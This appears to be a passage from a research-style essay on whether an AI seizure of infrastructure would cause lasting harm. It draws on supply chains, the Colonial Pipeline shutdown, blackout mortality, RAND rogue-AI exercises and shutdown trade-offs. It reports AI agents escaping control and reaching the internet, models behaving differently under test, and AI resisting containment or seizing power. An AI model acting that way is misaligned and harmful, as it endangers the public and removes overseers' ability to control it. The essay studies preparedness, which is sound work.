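Stocks are the simplest barrier to a spreading stoppage, and they work even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. They also tie up money and space, so many manufacturers hold only a few days' worth. A seizure might make stocks hard to use. When NotPetya shut down computers and gates at Maersk's terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, workers had to use paper, and customers could not easily collect containers that were already there. Buyers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need, so stocks run out sooner for everyone else.

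Buying the same input from several suppliers greatly reduces the harm when one of them is disrupted. Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2025), in *Multisourcing and Supply Chain Disruptions*, repeated the Barrot and Sauvagnat analysis with 52 disasters. Firms that spread their purchases across many suppliers in an industry had a 55% to 70% smaller fall in sales growth when a disaster struck one of their suppliers. They shifted their buying to unaffected suppliers, but the increase, about 3 percentage points, came roughly a year after the disaster, so in the first months they probably benefited mainly from having a smaller share of their inputs at risk.

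In the same study's economic model, spreading purchases fully across suppliers could reduce the fall in national output by up to 90%. This is an upper limit under favourable assumptions, since a specialised part may have only one maker. A second supplier is also little help if the same failure stops both suppliers. The NotPetya malware, for example, stopped both Maersk and a FedEx delivery business.

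Inoue and Todo, in *Mitigating the propagation of negative shocks due to supply chain disruptions*, also identify substitution as the key to slowing the spread. They attribute much of the spread's speed to hubs, which are firms with many partners. To find out which hubs lack a substitute, a government would need a map of who supplies whom, but Pichler reports that policymakers typically lack even national maps.

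Credit protects firms that are short of cash but otherwise sound. Customers of the firms hit by NotPetya drew more heavily on loans that their banks had already agreed to provide. The banks did not increase the total they were willing to lend, so it mattered that these loans had been agreed beforehand. The banks charged these customers higher interest because they considered them riskier, but the customers repaid as reliably as other firms.

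After the JLR attack, the British government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion commercial loan to the company. JLR began restarting production in phases in early October, according to teiss, a cybersecurity publication. The loan could help the small firms in the supply chain only if JLR passed the money on, by paying them early or ordering more. Even a direct loan to a supplier, like central-bank lending to a bank, might only postpone its failure if the lost orders never came back.

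## How containing the AI can add to the damage

Whoever has to end a seizure must either leave the affected system running while the AI may still be in it, or shut it down and lose the service. In the payment example, the banks' own freeze on payments left the haulage firm without diesel.

In principle, shutting down is the better choice when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the AI is still in the system, H is the further harm it would do there, and C is the harm the shutdown would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI could do another £400 million of damage and that each day offline costs £20 million. If engineers need one day to check the system, they should shut it down whenever p is above 5%. If they need five days, the shutdown costs £100 million and p has to be above 25%. In practice C may rise faster than the number of days, because customers run out of stock, and nobody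 making the decision knows any of the three numbers well.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

In 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline had to make this choice within about an hour. Its 5,500 miles of pipe run from Texas to New Jersey and carry about 2.5 million barrels of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day, roughly 45% of what the US East Coast uses. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had copied data and encrypted files on Colonial's business network.

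Joseph Blount, the chief executive, later told a Senate committee that staff began stopping the pipeline at about 5:55 and had stopped all of it by 6:10. They did not know whether the attackers could reach the operational technology that runs the pumps and valves, and they wanted to keep the attack from spreading. Investigators found no evidence that it had reached that technology. CNN reported that the company also stopped the pipeline because the attack had disabled its billing system and it feared it could not work out what customers owed.

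Colonial stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes but did not begin to restart it until about 5 p.m. on 12 May, nearly five and a half days later. At its usual rate, the pipeline would have carried about 13.6 million barrels in that time, though the actual shortfall was somewhat smaller because staff ran some lines by hand. Before restarting, the company had more than 50 people walking or driving along the route each day to inspect it. Normal service returned on 15 May.

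Drivers made the shortage worse. GasBuddy, which tracks fuel prices and shortages, estimated that US petrol demand on Monday 10 May was 20% higher than a week earlier, and about 40% higher across five south-eastern states. With demand 40% higher, a filling station with five days' petrol runs out in about three and a half. On 14 May, two days after the restart, roughly 16,000 stations had no petrol, including nearly nine in ten of those in Washington, DC. Nobody can say exactly how much of this was due to panic buying, but drivers also emptied stations in Florida, where most petrol arrives by ship rather than through the pipeline.

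The shutdown looks unnecessary only in hindsight, because nobody at Colonial could have known at six in the morning that the attackers were never in the pipeline's controls. Blount said he authorised a ransom of $4.4 million because executives were unsure how far the attackers had got and how long recovery would take. The decryption tool they paid for was so slow that the company relied partly on its own backups.

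### From detection to restart

The criminals at Colonial revealed themselves with a ransom note because they wanted to be paid. They had been inside the network since at least 29 April and might have stayed longer if they had not left the note. An AI may have no reason to announce itself, and OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents had reached the internet. In July 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published a study of how ready governments and companies are for an AI that escapes human control. The study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no agreement on which warning signs matter. Detection relies mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Late detection allows more damage and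 also lengthens the investigation, because each extra day adds records and machines to check.

Working out who is responsible for an intrusion is slow because intruders usually work through somebody else's computers. Hugging Face announced its July intrusion before it knew whose agents were involved. Until defenders know which company is running the model, they cannot ask it to switch the model off, which may be the quickest and least disruptive remedy. They can isolate their own systems in the meantime.

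Isolation means cutting off the affected part from everything else. The technical work may take minutes, as it did at Colonial, but someone must have the authority to order it and must know what else will stop. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Officials who wait for certainty risk having to shut down far more later.

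Verification is usually harder, because engineers have to show that the AI is gone and has left nothing harmful behind. They can rarely be certain, and waiting until they are can be a mistake. In the invented example, suppose checks have reduced p to 2%. Restarting now has an expected loss of £8 million, which is less than the £20 million cost of another day offline, even if that day would remove all the remaining risk. But if the AI could do £4 billion of damage, the expected loss is £80 million, and the extra day is worth the cost.

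Restarting takes time even after engineers are satisfied that it is safe. Ireland's public health service, the HSE, switched off all its computer systems on 14 May 2021 after a ransomware attack. The attackers released a decryption key six days later, but PwC, which reviewed the incident for the HSE, found that staff did not finish decrypting the servers until 21 September. Hospitals cancelled appointments and worked on paper for weeks. PwC also found that the attackers had entered the systems on 18 March and set off several alerts that nobody followed up properly, so much of the disruption from the shutdown resulted from the failure to act on those early warnings.

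### The "robot insurgency" exercise

RAND has also tested how American officials might respond if they did not know who was attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, advising the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

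In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

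Players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and China's rapid help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Players saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A government that wrongly blamed China early on might therefore create a military crisis and lose China's help in containing the AI.

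Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But fear of further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive and disruptive action. In all four runs, they doubted that the United States could shut down the affected kinds of machine on a wide scale. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines but had no list of them. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic harm their emergency measures would do.

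Players in two runs worried about how the public would react. Some thought civilians should help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others thought this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

An exercise like this cannot predict what a real government would do. The groups were small, the designers adjusted the scenario between runs, and Smith and colleagues report the themes of the discussions without counting votes. The scenario is also far worse than a partial seizure. Still, the difficulty over attribution would also arise in a smaller incident, and the players were at least the kind of people a president would consult. RAND is building a larger body of evidence. Girven reports 52 runs across nine AI crisis scenarios.

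### Suspicion without an AI

The American public faced a milder version of the same problem in November 2026. Systems at United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase failed on the 16th, soon after the Microsoft and air traffic failures. That evening a Fox News host told the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, that some people were beginning to panic, particularly about the banks. According to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026), Mullin replied that the government's cybersecurity agency thought the failures were unrelated and did not look like an attack. He said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack, but did not explain the figure.

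He then offered another theory. An unnamed contact in the technology industry had told him that AI programs able to write and repair their own code might be overwhelming older systems, which Mullin said "kind of makes sense". He gave no technical evidence, as Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) pointed out, and investigators and the companies blamed separate technical faults. But the Hindustan Times presented his second-hand guess as an official finding in its headline, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

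People were already worried. Vice President JD Vance said many of his friends had asked whether they should build a bunker or stock up on food and water, according to *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media. He told them no. Hindustan Times also linked to a report of "blackout" conspiracy theories about a routine test of the emergency alert system on 17 November.

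This is evidence of anxiety, not of measurable harm. But suspicion can do damage when people act on it. In May 2019, customers in west London queued to empty their accounts and safe-deposit boxes at Metro Bank, a British bank, after false rumours spread on WhatsApp that it was in trouble. Florida's drivers in 2021 were reacting to a real event, but most of their fuel supply was safe.

A false suspicion of AI could also delay repairs. The FAA reopened American airspace within hours on 13 November. If it had believed that an AI was in its network, it would almost certainly have had to search for it first. The opposite mistake is dangerous too, because engineers who mistake a seizure for an ordinary bug may restart the system with the AI still in it. Officials do need to say something while the cause is unknown. Mullin's first message, that there was no sign of an attack and the failures seemed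 unrelated, was useful, but the theory he added made it less useful.

### Drastic global options

The harm from containment would be greatest if an AI had spread around the world and governments tried to stop it everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice. All three are for an AI that poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government, which is a far more serious threat than a partial seizure.

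The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer, who works at RAND, considers the effect on the AI highly uncertain. The pulse could do enormous damage to power grids, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and retaliate. It could also leave people worse off than the AI, since they would need computers, telephones and electricity to keep fighting.

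Shutting down the global internet would be less violent but probably wouldn't work fully, because the internet has many separate routes and owners. It would also disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the industrial systems that depend on it. Even a successful shutdown would only confine the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and coordinate that work without the internet.

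The third option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. This would be more targeted, but such programs are speculative and might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, but notes that these would probably work better when people know which machines to target. After a partial seizure they often would know, so his pessimism does not apply to smaller episodes.

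### Making shutdowns less harmful

Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown that does so much harm, even when they should act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore proposes "resilience to containment measures", which means preparing society to cope with the shutdown itself.

He sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they interrupt. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing a region's cloud computing or part of a network. Class 2 shuts down essentials such as electricity on a wide scale, and could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. He argues that the damage needed to justify each class should roughly equal the damage that class would do. A contained episode like the one in the payment example would normally need only Class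 0, though he warns that recovering even from those incidents may not be easy.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes two kinds of containment. When the problem is automated systems interacting too fast, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. When an AI is resisting, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Lifting them sooner would leave the threat in place after the shutdown had already done damage. Containment does more damage the longer verification takes, so preparation matters most in this second case.

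His reasoning follows from the inequality above. Stocks of food and medicine, spare power supplies and plans for keeping government running would reduce C. Officials could then justify a shutdown at a lower p, and would be more likely to order one in time. He adds that an AI considering whether to seize power might be deterred if it expected people to be willing to shut things down. This is speculative, since it assumes the AI plans in this way and believes the threat.

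Gruetzemacher doesn't discuss that the proposal would lead to more false alarms. If preparation cut the daily cost of a shutdown in the invented example from £20 million to £4 million, a one-day shutdown would be worthwhile at a p of 1% instead of 5%. But each false alarm would cost a fifth as much, so their total cost would rise only if there were more than five times as many.

A more serious difficulty is that governments may not pay for these measures. Gruetzemacher calls them politically tractable, but he also writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He thinks circuit breakers could come sooner because they resemble existing safety devices. The stocks and backups would also help in storms, wars and ordinary outages, so they are easier to justify than a measure that helps only against AI. His framework leaves out detection and verification,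 and he acknowledges that it does not explain how people would tell an accident from an adversary in time to choose between the two styles. His agreement with RAND is not independent support, because he builds on its work and peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

### Can isolation be narrow and cheap?

Many engineers would say that having to choose between leaving an intruder in a system and shutting the system down is a sign of poor preparation. An operator who has divided the system well and practised isolating its parts can cut off one part and keep the rest working.

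Several incidents support this. In March 2019 ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company disconnected its plants from its network and refused to pay the ransom. The smelters kept running under manual control, although output fell sharply in the division that makes finished aluminium parts. The attack cost Hydro tens of millions of dollars but caused nothing like the shortages that followed the Colonial shutdown. Hugging Face's repairs after the July intrusion also caused no reported disruption to the businesses that use it.

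Drills help too. Netflix regularly practises moving its users out of a whole region of Amazon's cloud. When Amazon's DynamoDB database failed in Virginia in September 2015, some large websites were down for hours, but Netflix reported only a brief dip in service and credited its drills.

The evidence is good but covers the easier cases. Netflix could move its users because it paid for working copies of its service elsewhere and knew that the fault was in Virginia. If an intruder had held passwords that worked in every region, the other copies would have been suspect too. Hydro could run its smelters by hand, but a stock exchange or a payment system cannot be run that way. Isolation can also be too narrow. OpenAI took its compromised software service offline in early July, but its agents reached the internet three days later.

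RAND's players wanted targeted shutdowns too, and thought the government was poorly equipped to carry them out. A company practising on its own machines has a much easier task than a government dealing with thousands of private owners, some of them abroad. If a seizure is confined to one well-run company, staff should often be able to isolate only the affected machines, provided they can quickly establish which machines the AI hasn't reached. On the morning of 7 May, Colonial's staff could not tell whether the attack had reached the pipeline's controls. If they had been able to confirm within a few hours that it had not, and had kept another way to bill customers, they might have avoided most of the five-day stoppage.

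## What makes damage last after control is restored

The third claim in the argument is that the harm does not heal. How much a disruption costs depends on its duration as well as its depth:

total loss = average share of output lost × duration

A region that loses 3% of its output for two years loses about 22 days' output in total. That is roughly 36 times the 0.6 of a day's output it would lose from a 30% drop lasting two days, though on most days few people would notice the smaller drop.

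Most recoveries are gradual. If the shortfall in output halves at regular intervals, the total loss is the initial shortfall times the halving time, divided by 0.69. A 10% shortfall that halves every week adds up to about one day's output, while one that halves every year adds up to about 53 days' output. Slow repair can therefore cause far more loss than a severe first day.

The formula gives the same loss for a town with no water for three days and a town that is 3% short for 100 days, although people in the second town can get by with small savings such as shorter showers. It also leaves out deaths, which no later effort can reverse.

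### Deaths after short blackouts

The August 2003 blackout lasted two days in New York City. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, used data from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died there without the blackout, allowing for the weather and the time of year. They found that accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in total.

After the blackout, the risk of death in New York stayed slightly raised for the rest of the month. There was no dip in deaths soon afterwards, which would have been a sign that some of the people who died were so ill that they would have died within days anyway. Epidemiologists call this mortality displacement.

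The result for the Iberian blackout of April 2025 is less clear. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The official count was seven. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the excess. Over the whole week, the estimate falls to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Displacement (deaths brought forward by a few days) could explain the drop, but so could the extra noise from adding four ordinary days. Portugal had no clear excess over either period.

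*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar earlier estimate of 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, but the estimate's range included zero.

New York's death toll was about three times Spain's relative to population. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mild weather helped keep Spain's toll down in 2025. Blackouts are much worse in severe cold, as the hundreds of deaths in Texas in 2021 show. The same AI-caused outage could therefore do much more lasting harm in January than in April.

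### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. Good Morning America (2018) reported that the utility took 328 days to restore power to what it counted as its last customers, though homes with damaged wiring still had to wait.

The government at first attributed 64 deaths to Hurricane Maria. In *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) compared all deaths up to the following February with the number expected from earlier years. They estimated 1,191 extra deaths assuming the population had followed census estimates, and 2,975 after accounting for the many people who had left. The second figure is higher because fewer deaths would be expected in a smaller population. They preferred that figure, and it became the official estimate.

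Studies using other methods produced different estimates, all far above 64. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 1,650 more deaths in the six months after the storm than in the same months a year earlier, without adjusting for departures. A household survey led by Harvard researchers found that the death rate had risen by 62%, though PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico* gives a range of 11% to 114% for that increase. Bettam (2022), in *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria*, describes research that found 514 deaths on the US mainland among people who had left Puerto Rico.

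Much of the increase came from illnesses that people normally survive with regular treatment. Cowan and colleagues found that the risk of dying from sepsis rose by 43%, from kidney failure by 17% and from diabetes by 15%. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found that the excess risk in the poorest municipalities lasted throughout their study period.

The hurricane also flooded homes and cut people off from clinics, so the blackout did not cause all of these deaths. Florida's nursing homes allow a cleaner comparison because Hurricane Irma cut power to some of them in 2017 but not others. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that mortality among residents of the homes that lost power was roughly 25% higher after seven days and about 10% higher after 30 days. The homes may have differed in other ways, but both groups of residents had been through the same storm.

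The effects of a disaster may last for years after it ends. In *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, Young and Hsiang (2024) studied 501 storms and found that a state's death rate stayed above normal for about 14 years after each one. They estimate that the average storm led to 7,000 to 11,000 early deaths, while official statistics record an average of 24. Nearly all the infants in this total died more than 21 months after the storm, so they had not yet been conceived when it struck. They suggest that families may spend their savings on repairs and have less for health care later, or that local governments may cut other services, but they did not test these explanations.

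The study compares each state with itself before and after storms that arrive more or less at random, which is a good way to identify a cause, and the method found no effect when the researchers shuffled the storm dates. But a slight error in estimating what a state's death rate would otherwise have been could add up to thousands of deaths over 14 years, so the estimated number of deaths needs more confirmation than the finding that storms increase them. The result also may not apply to a software outage, because storms wreck houses, and an outage that left people no poorer would have no obvious way to kill them a decade later.

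### Destroyed equipment

Large power transformers are among the hardest parts of a grid to replace. They change the voltage where power stations and cities connect to high-voltage lines. The largest weigh about 400 tons, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026). Manufacturers make only about 1.3 of each design on average, so one site's spare often will not fit another.

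American buyers waited two to three years for a power transformer, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). The largest units can take longer. The head of Hitachi Energy, a major manufacturer, told S&P Global that waits were up to 40 months. A survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA) found waits of up to four years, as did PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). But the consultancy Rystad Energy thinks the worst may have passed for some products and regions, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*.

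Demand for transformers has grown faster than factories can increase production. Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske estimate in *Transformer troubles* that American supply falls 30% short of demand and that imports make up 80% of that supply. Only one American company makes the special steel used in transformer cores. Manufacturers also say they cannot find enough skilled workers, and some hesitate to build factories because demand might fall again.

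The published waits are for ordinary transformer orders in a crowded market. After a disaster, a government could move an urgent order to the front of the queue, and utilities could use spares or refurbish old units. A transmission grid is also a mesh, so it can often route power around one missing transformer. The published waits therefore overstate how long customers would be without power if one or two units failed. If fifty failed at once, the waits might understate it, because the replacement orders would join a queue that is already too long.

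Most blackouts do not destroy transformers. In the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, relays disconnected equipment before it suffered much damage, so engineers could restore the grid by black start within hours or days. To cause damage that lasted years, an AI would have to physically break machinery, and few people are known to have done that through a computer. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that is thought to have wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran. It was widely attributed to two governments that had plenty of time and extensive intelligence on that one plant.

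### Lost and untrusted data

Lost data can be as hard to replace as a transformer. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed a storage system that held civil servants' work files. The system had no backup elsewhere, so any files that people had not also saved on their own computers were lost. Most organisations keep copies and can usually restore the data they lose.

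False records are harder to fix, because the backups may be false too. Suppose hospital staff discover that an AI has been altering patient records for 11 days. They could restore the backup from the day before the changes began, but they would lose 11 days of real test results and prescriptions. Or they could keep the current records and check them. If 20 people each check 250 records a day, checking 100,000 takes 20 days, and doctors have to treat patients in the meantime without knowing which records are accurate.

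False records do more harm if nobody suspects them. From 1999, faulty accounting software at the British Post Office showed shortfalls that did not exist. The courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in its branches, and Parliament cleared most of them only in 2024. By then, some had gone to prison or lost their homes, and some had died. If an investigation after a seizure missed a few false entries, they might likewise do more lasting harm than a wiped server that everyone knew about.

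### Debt, skills and coordination

Wind damage was only one reason Puerto Rico's blackout lasted so long, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019). The island's utility was insolvent and had stopped cutting back trees near its lines, which made the damage worse. Crews and materials were harder to get to an island than to a mainland state. The Army engineers who led the federal repairs had no contract in place that would have let them start at once. Restoration took 11 months in Puerto Rico and about five in the US Virgin Islands, which were hit by the same year's hurricanes but have a much smaller grid.

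Federal funding has not fixed Puerto Rico's grid, and in April 2025 the whole island lost power again for almost two days. According to GAO's *Puerto Rico Grid Recovery* (2026), federal agencies have committed about $14 billion to the grid since 2017, but around three-quarters remains unspent. By February 2026, federal money had paid to clear trees from about 400 of a planned 16,000 miles of line. People involved in the work blamed slow reviews, staff turnover, the utility's finances and uncertainty about who was responsible for what. GAO found no formal arrangement that brought all the relevant agencies together.

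Puerto Rico started with a neglected grid and a utility about $9 billion in debt, and later earthquakes and another hurricane set back its recovery. A solvent utility with neighbours on the same land mass would probably do far better after a seizure. But it could end up in a similar position if the seizure ruined its finances, or if several agencies had to agree on what was safe to reconnect.

### Do economies recover?

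Economists disagree about whether disasters leave scars, partly because they have measured different things.

The pessimistic evidence concerns whole countries. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, used data from many countries and found that output losses from financial crises are highly persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but not after financial crises. In an earlier version, they concluded that countries do not, on average, regain the output they lose relative to trend.

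After a crisis, an economy can return to its old growth rate and still remain smaller than it would have been. Suppose an economy normally grows by 3% a year, and a crisis leaves it 5% below its old path. If it then grows by 3% a year again, it will still be 5% below that path ten years later, and its losses over the decade will add up to about half a year's output.

This design follows each country over time, so it can detect a nationwide loss, but nobody knows how output would have grown without the crisis. Cerra and Saxena found that people tended to be too optimistic about growth before financial crises, so some of the "lost" output may never have been attainable. The results also depend on how researchers date the events. A later comment on *Growth Dynamics* corrected the coding of civil wars and found that the average one reduces output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis in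 the study.

Studies of wartime bombing give some hope that even severe physical damage need not last. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of all the buildings in the 66 Japanese cities it targeted. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that most cities returned to their former place in the population ranking within about 15 years. *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared heavily bombed districts with others and found that by 2002, about 30 years after the bombing, there was no lasting effect on local poverty, consumption, literacy or population density.

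Both studies compare places within one country, so they cannot show how war affected the country as a whole. If bombing had left every Vietnamese district 10% poorer, the districts would still look alike. Miguel and Roland acknowledge this limitation. The Japanese study measures population, which is a poor measure of how well people lived, and it assumes without argument that 15 years is a reasonable time to wait. By the formula above, the total loss can be very large even if recovery is complete after 15 years.

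A city can therefore regain its rank while its country remains poorer than it would have been. The bombed places also had help. Trams were running again on part of Hiroshima's network three days after the atomic bomb because workers and supplies could come from outside the ruins. In Vietnam, the government invested heavily in the damaged areas. These examples suggest that a region damaged by a seizure could recover, but they are less reassuring if no other region is able to help.

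How long the damage from a contained episode lasts also depends on the kind of shock. The financial crises in Cerra and Saxena's data mostly grew out of weaknesses in the affected economies, such as too much debt. A few days of frozen payments in a healthy economy would be a different kind of shock, unless they set off such a crisis.

### The Lloyd's scenarios

No known cyberattack has caused losses on the scale of a national recession, so estimates of such losses come from models. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published two of the best-known estimates with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies.

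*Business Blackout* (2015) describes a scenario in which attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power. Some get it back within a day, but others wait for weeks. The estimated cost to the American economy over five years is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, which assumes more damaged generators and a longer outage. Those sums equal about 5 and 20 days of US output in 2015. Most of the loss comes from what businesses cannot make or sell.

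The second scenario, published in 2023, is an attack on a major financial payments system that disrupts businesses around the world. Its estimated cost over five years is $3.5 trillion, an average across three levels of severity that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. That average is less than 1% of the world's output over the five years, or about 12 days' worth.

All three versions of the payments scenario exceed the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and the worst version of the blackout just reaches it. But both scenarios assume that the attack succeeds, so they are not evidence that one would. Their totals depend heavily on how long the modellers assume the outage lasts and how quickly customers come back. Lloyd's also sells insurance against such events. The scenarios are most useful for showing where the money would be lost. Even in the worst of them, the economy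 shrinks but later grows again, so the damage is lasting but not permanent.

### What permanent damage would require

No one has measured the chance that humanity would never recover from a catastrophe, but we can describe what would have to go wrong.

Help from outside makes a great difference to how long a region can hold out. If it has some stocks of food, makes part of what it needs and receives another part from elsewhere, then

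days until stocks run out = days of stock ÷ (1 − share made locally − share brought in)

Suppose a region has ten days' food, produces 20% of what it eats and gets 70% from its neighbours during the emergency. Its stocks last 100 days. If the neighbours are in the same trouble and send nothing, the stocks last 12.5 days, or about 33 if everyone eats half as much. If repairs take 60 days, the region's food lasts long enough only with its neighbours' help. A blackout that would be a hardship for one region would therefore cause famine if it hit every region at once.

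Repairs would also slow down as supplies ran short. Water companies need electricity to pump water and chemical deliveries to make it safe. Power companies need fuel, spare parts and working telephones. Repair crews need to eat, and after a week or two many would stay at home to look after their families. For the damage to sustain itself this way, it would have to cover many regions at once and last until food, water and repairs were failing together. No past blackout, crash or outage has come near this. Puerto Rico's blackout lasted 11 months, but ships and planes kept bringing food and fuel.

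A few studies examine what would happen if the whole world lost electricity and industry for a long time, perhaps after a solar storm, a nuclear war or a very large cyberattack. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much maize, rice, wheat and soya yields would fall without new supplies of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Yields would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, if farmers used existing stocks carefully, and by 35% to 48% once the stocks were gone. The worst losses would be in regions that farm most intensively.

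By this estimate, more than half of the harvest would remain. A large share of the world's grain now feeds animals, and people could eat much of it instead. Farmers could also adapt in ways the model leaves out. But the estimate covers only what grows in the field. Without diesel, people would have to harvest the crops by hand and find another way to get them to cities of ten million people, and countries with food to spare might not share it.

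Estimates of the death toll are mostly guesswork. At a congressional hearing in 2008, William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, was asked about a novel in which 90% of Americans die after losing their infrastructure. He thought the figure was about right but admitted there was no experience to base it on. The figure has circulated ever since, though no published model supports it.

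Even a catastrophe of that size might not be permanent. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that if a collapse killed the great majority of people, some groups of survivors would very probably have enough supplies to live on while they relearned how to farm. The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), pointing out that the knowledge in libraries and existing tools and crops would give survivors a large head start over their ancestors. Sienicki and Sienicki add that civilisation could recover without reproducing today's institutions or technology, and that extinction would need a separate explanation because people live in so many different places and circumstances.

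Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of past societies, is more pessimistic in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). When earlier states fell, most of their people were farmers and could carry on without them. Few people in rich countries could do that now, and the states that might fall have nuclear weapons. MacAskill himself worries that later generations would find it harder to industrialise again once people had burned the most accessible coal.

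The hopeful case seems stronger on extinction, since it requires only that some groups survive somewhere. Both sides are extrapolating when they predict whether survivors would rebuild an industrial society, because history contains no global collapse. Neither side's argument gives reason to think that a brief seizure would be likely to cause a global collapse. To cause one, it would have to destroy equipment on several continents, or set off something that did, such as a war.

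Even without a famine, humanity could lose the ability to govern itself. After a frightening episode, a government might take emergency powers and keep them, or hand more of the grid and the payment system over to AI because people had proved too slow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such delegation does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still overrule the systems, replace them and change the arrangement. A country that rebuilt in a hurry could check this by asking whether anyone still knew how to run the grid and the payment system without the AI.

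## How far past cascades predict one caused by AI

Almost every cascade on record has stopped, and people have then repaired most of the damage. Spain had its power back within a day, share prices recovered within half an hour in 2010, and Maersk rebuilt its computers in ten days. There is good reason to think a cascade started by an AI would end in much the same way, since most of what spreads a failure doesn't depend on what started it. For example, a power line that trips puts the same extra load on neighbouring lines whether the cause was a false command or a tree.

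### The worst case may not have happened yet

One objection is that the record may be too short to include the worst cascades. Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so the largest one so far is a poor guide to the largest possible. Suppose events get 10^a times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. Over a future period as long as the record, the chance of an event more than c times the size of the largest so far is roughly

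1 ÷ (1 + c^a)

If a is 1, the chance of a new record is one in two, the chance of an event at least twice as large as the old record is one in three, and the chance of one at least ten times as large is one in eleven. If a is 3, that last chance falls to about one in a thousand.

This is a good reason to expect cascades larger than any so far, but the pattern can't hold at every size. A blackout can't be bigger than the grid, and the Iberian blackout already cut off all demand in both countries. Future blackouts could exceed past ones more in duration than in area. A heavy tail in size also doesn't show that the largest events would be beyond repair.

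### Does the record leave out the societies that failed?

Another objection is that the records come only from survivors. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that observers cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that killed all observers, so estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low. Outage statistics, likewise, could not include a cascade that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to consult them.

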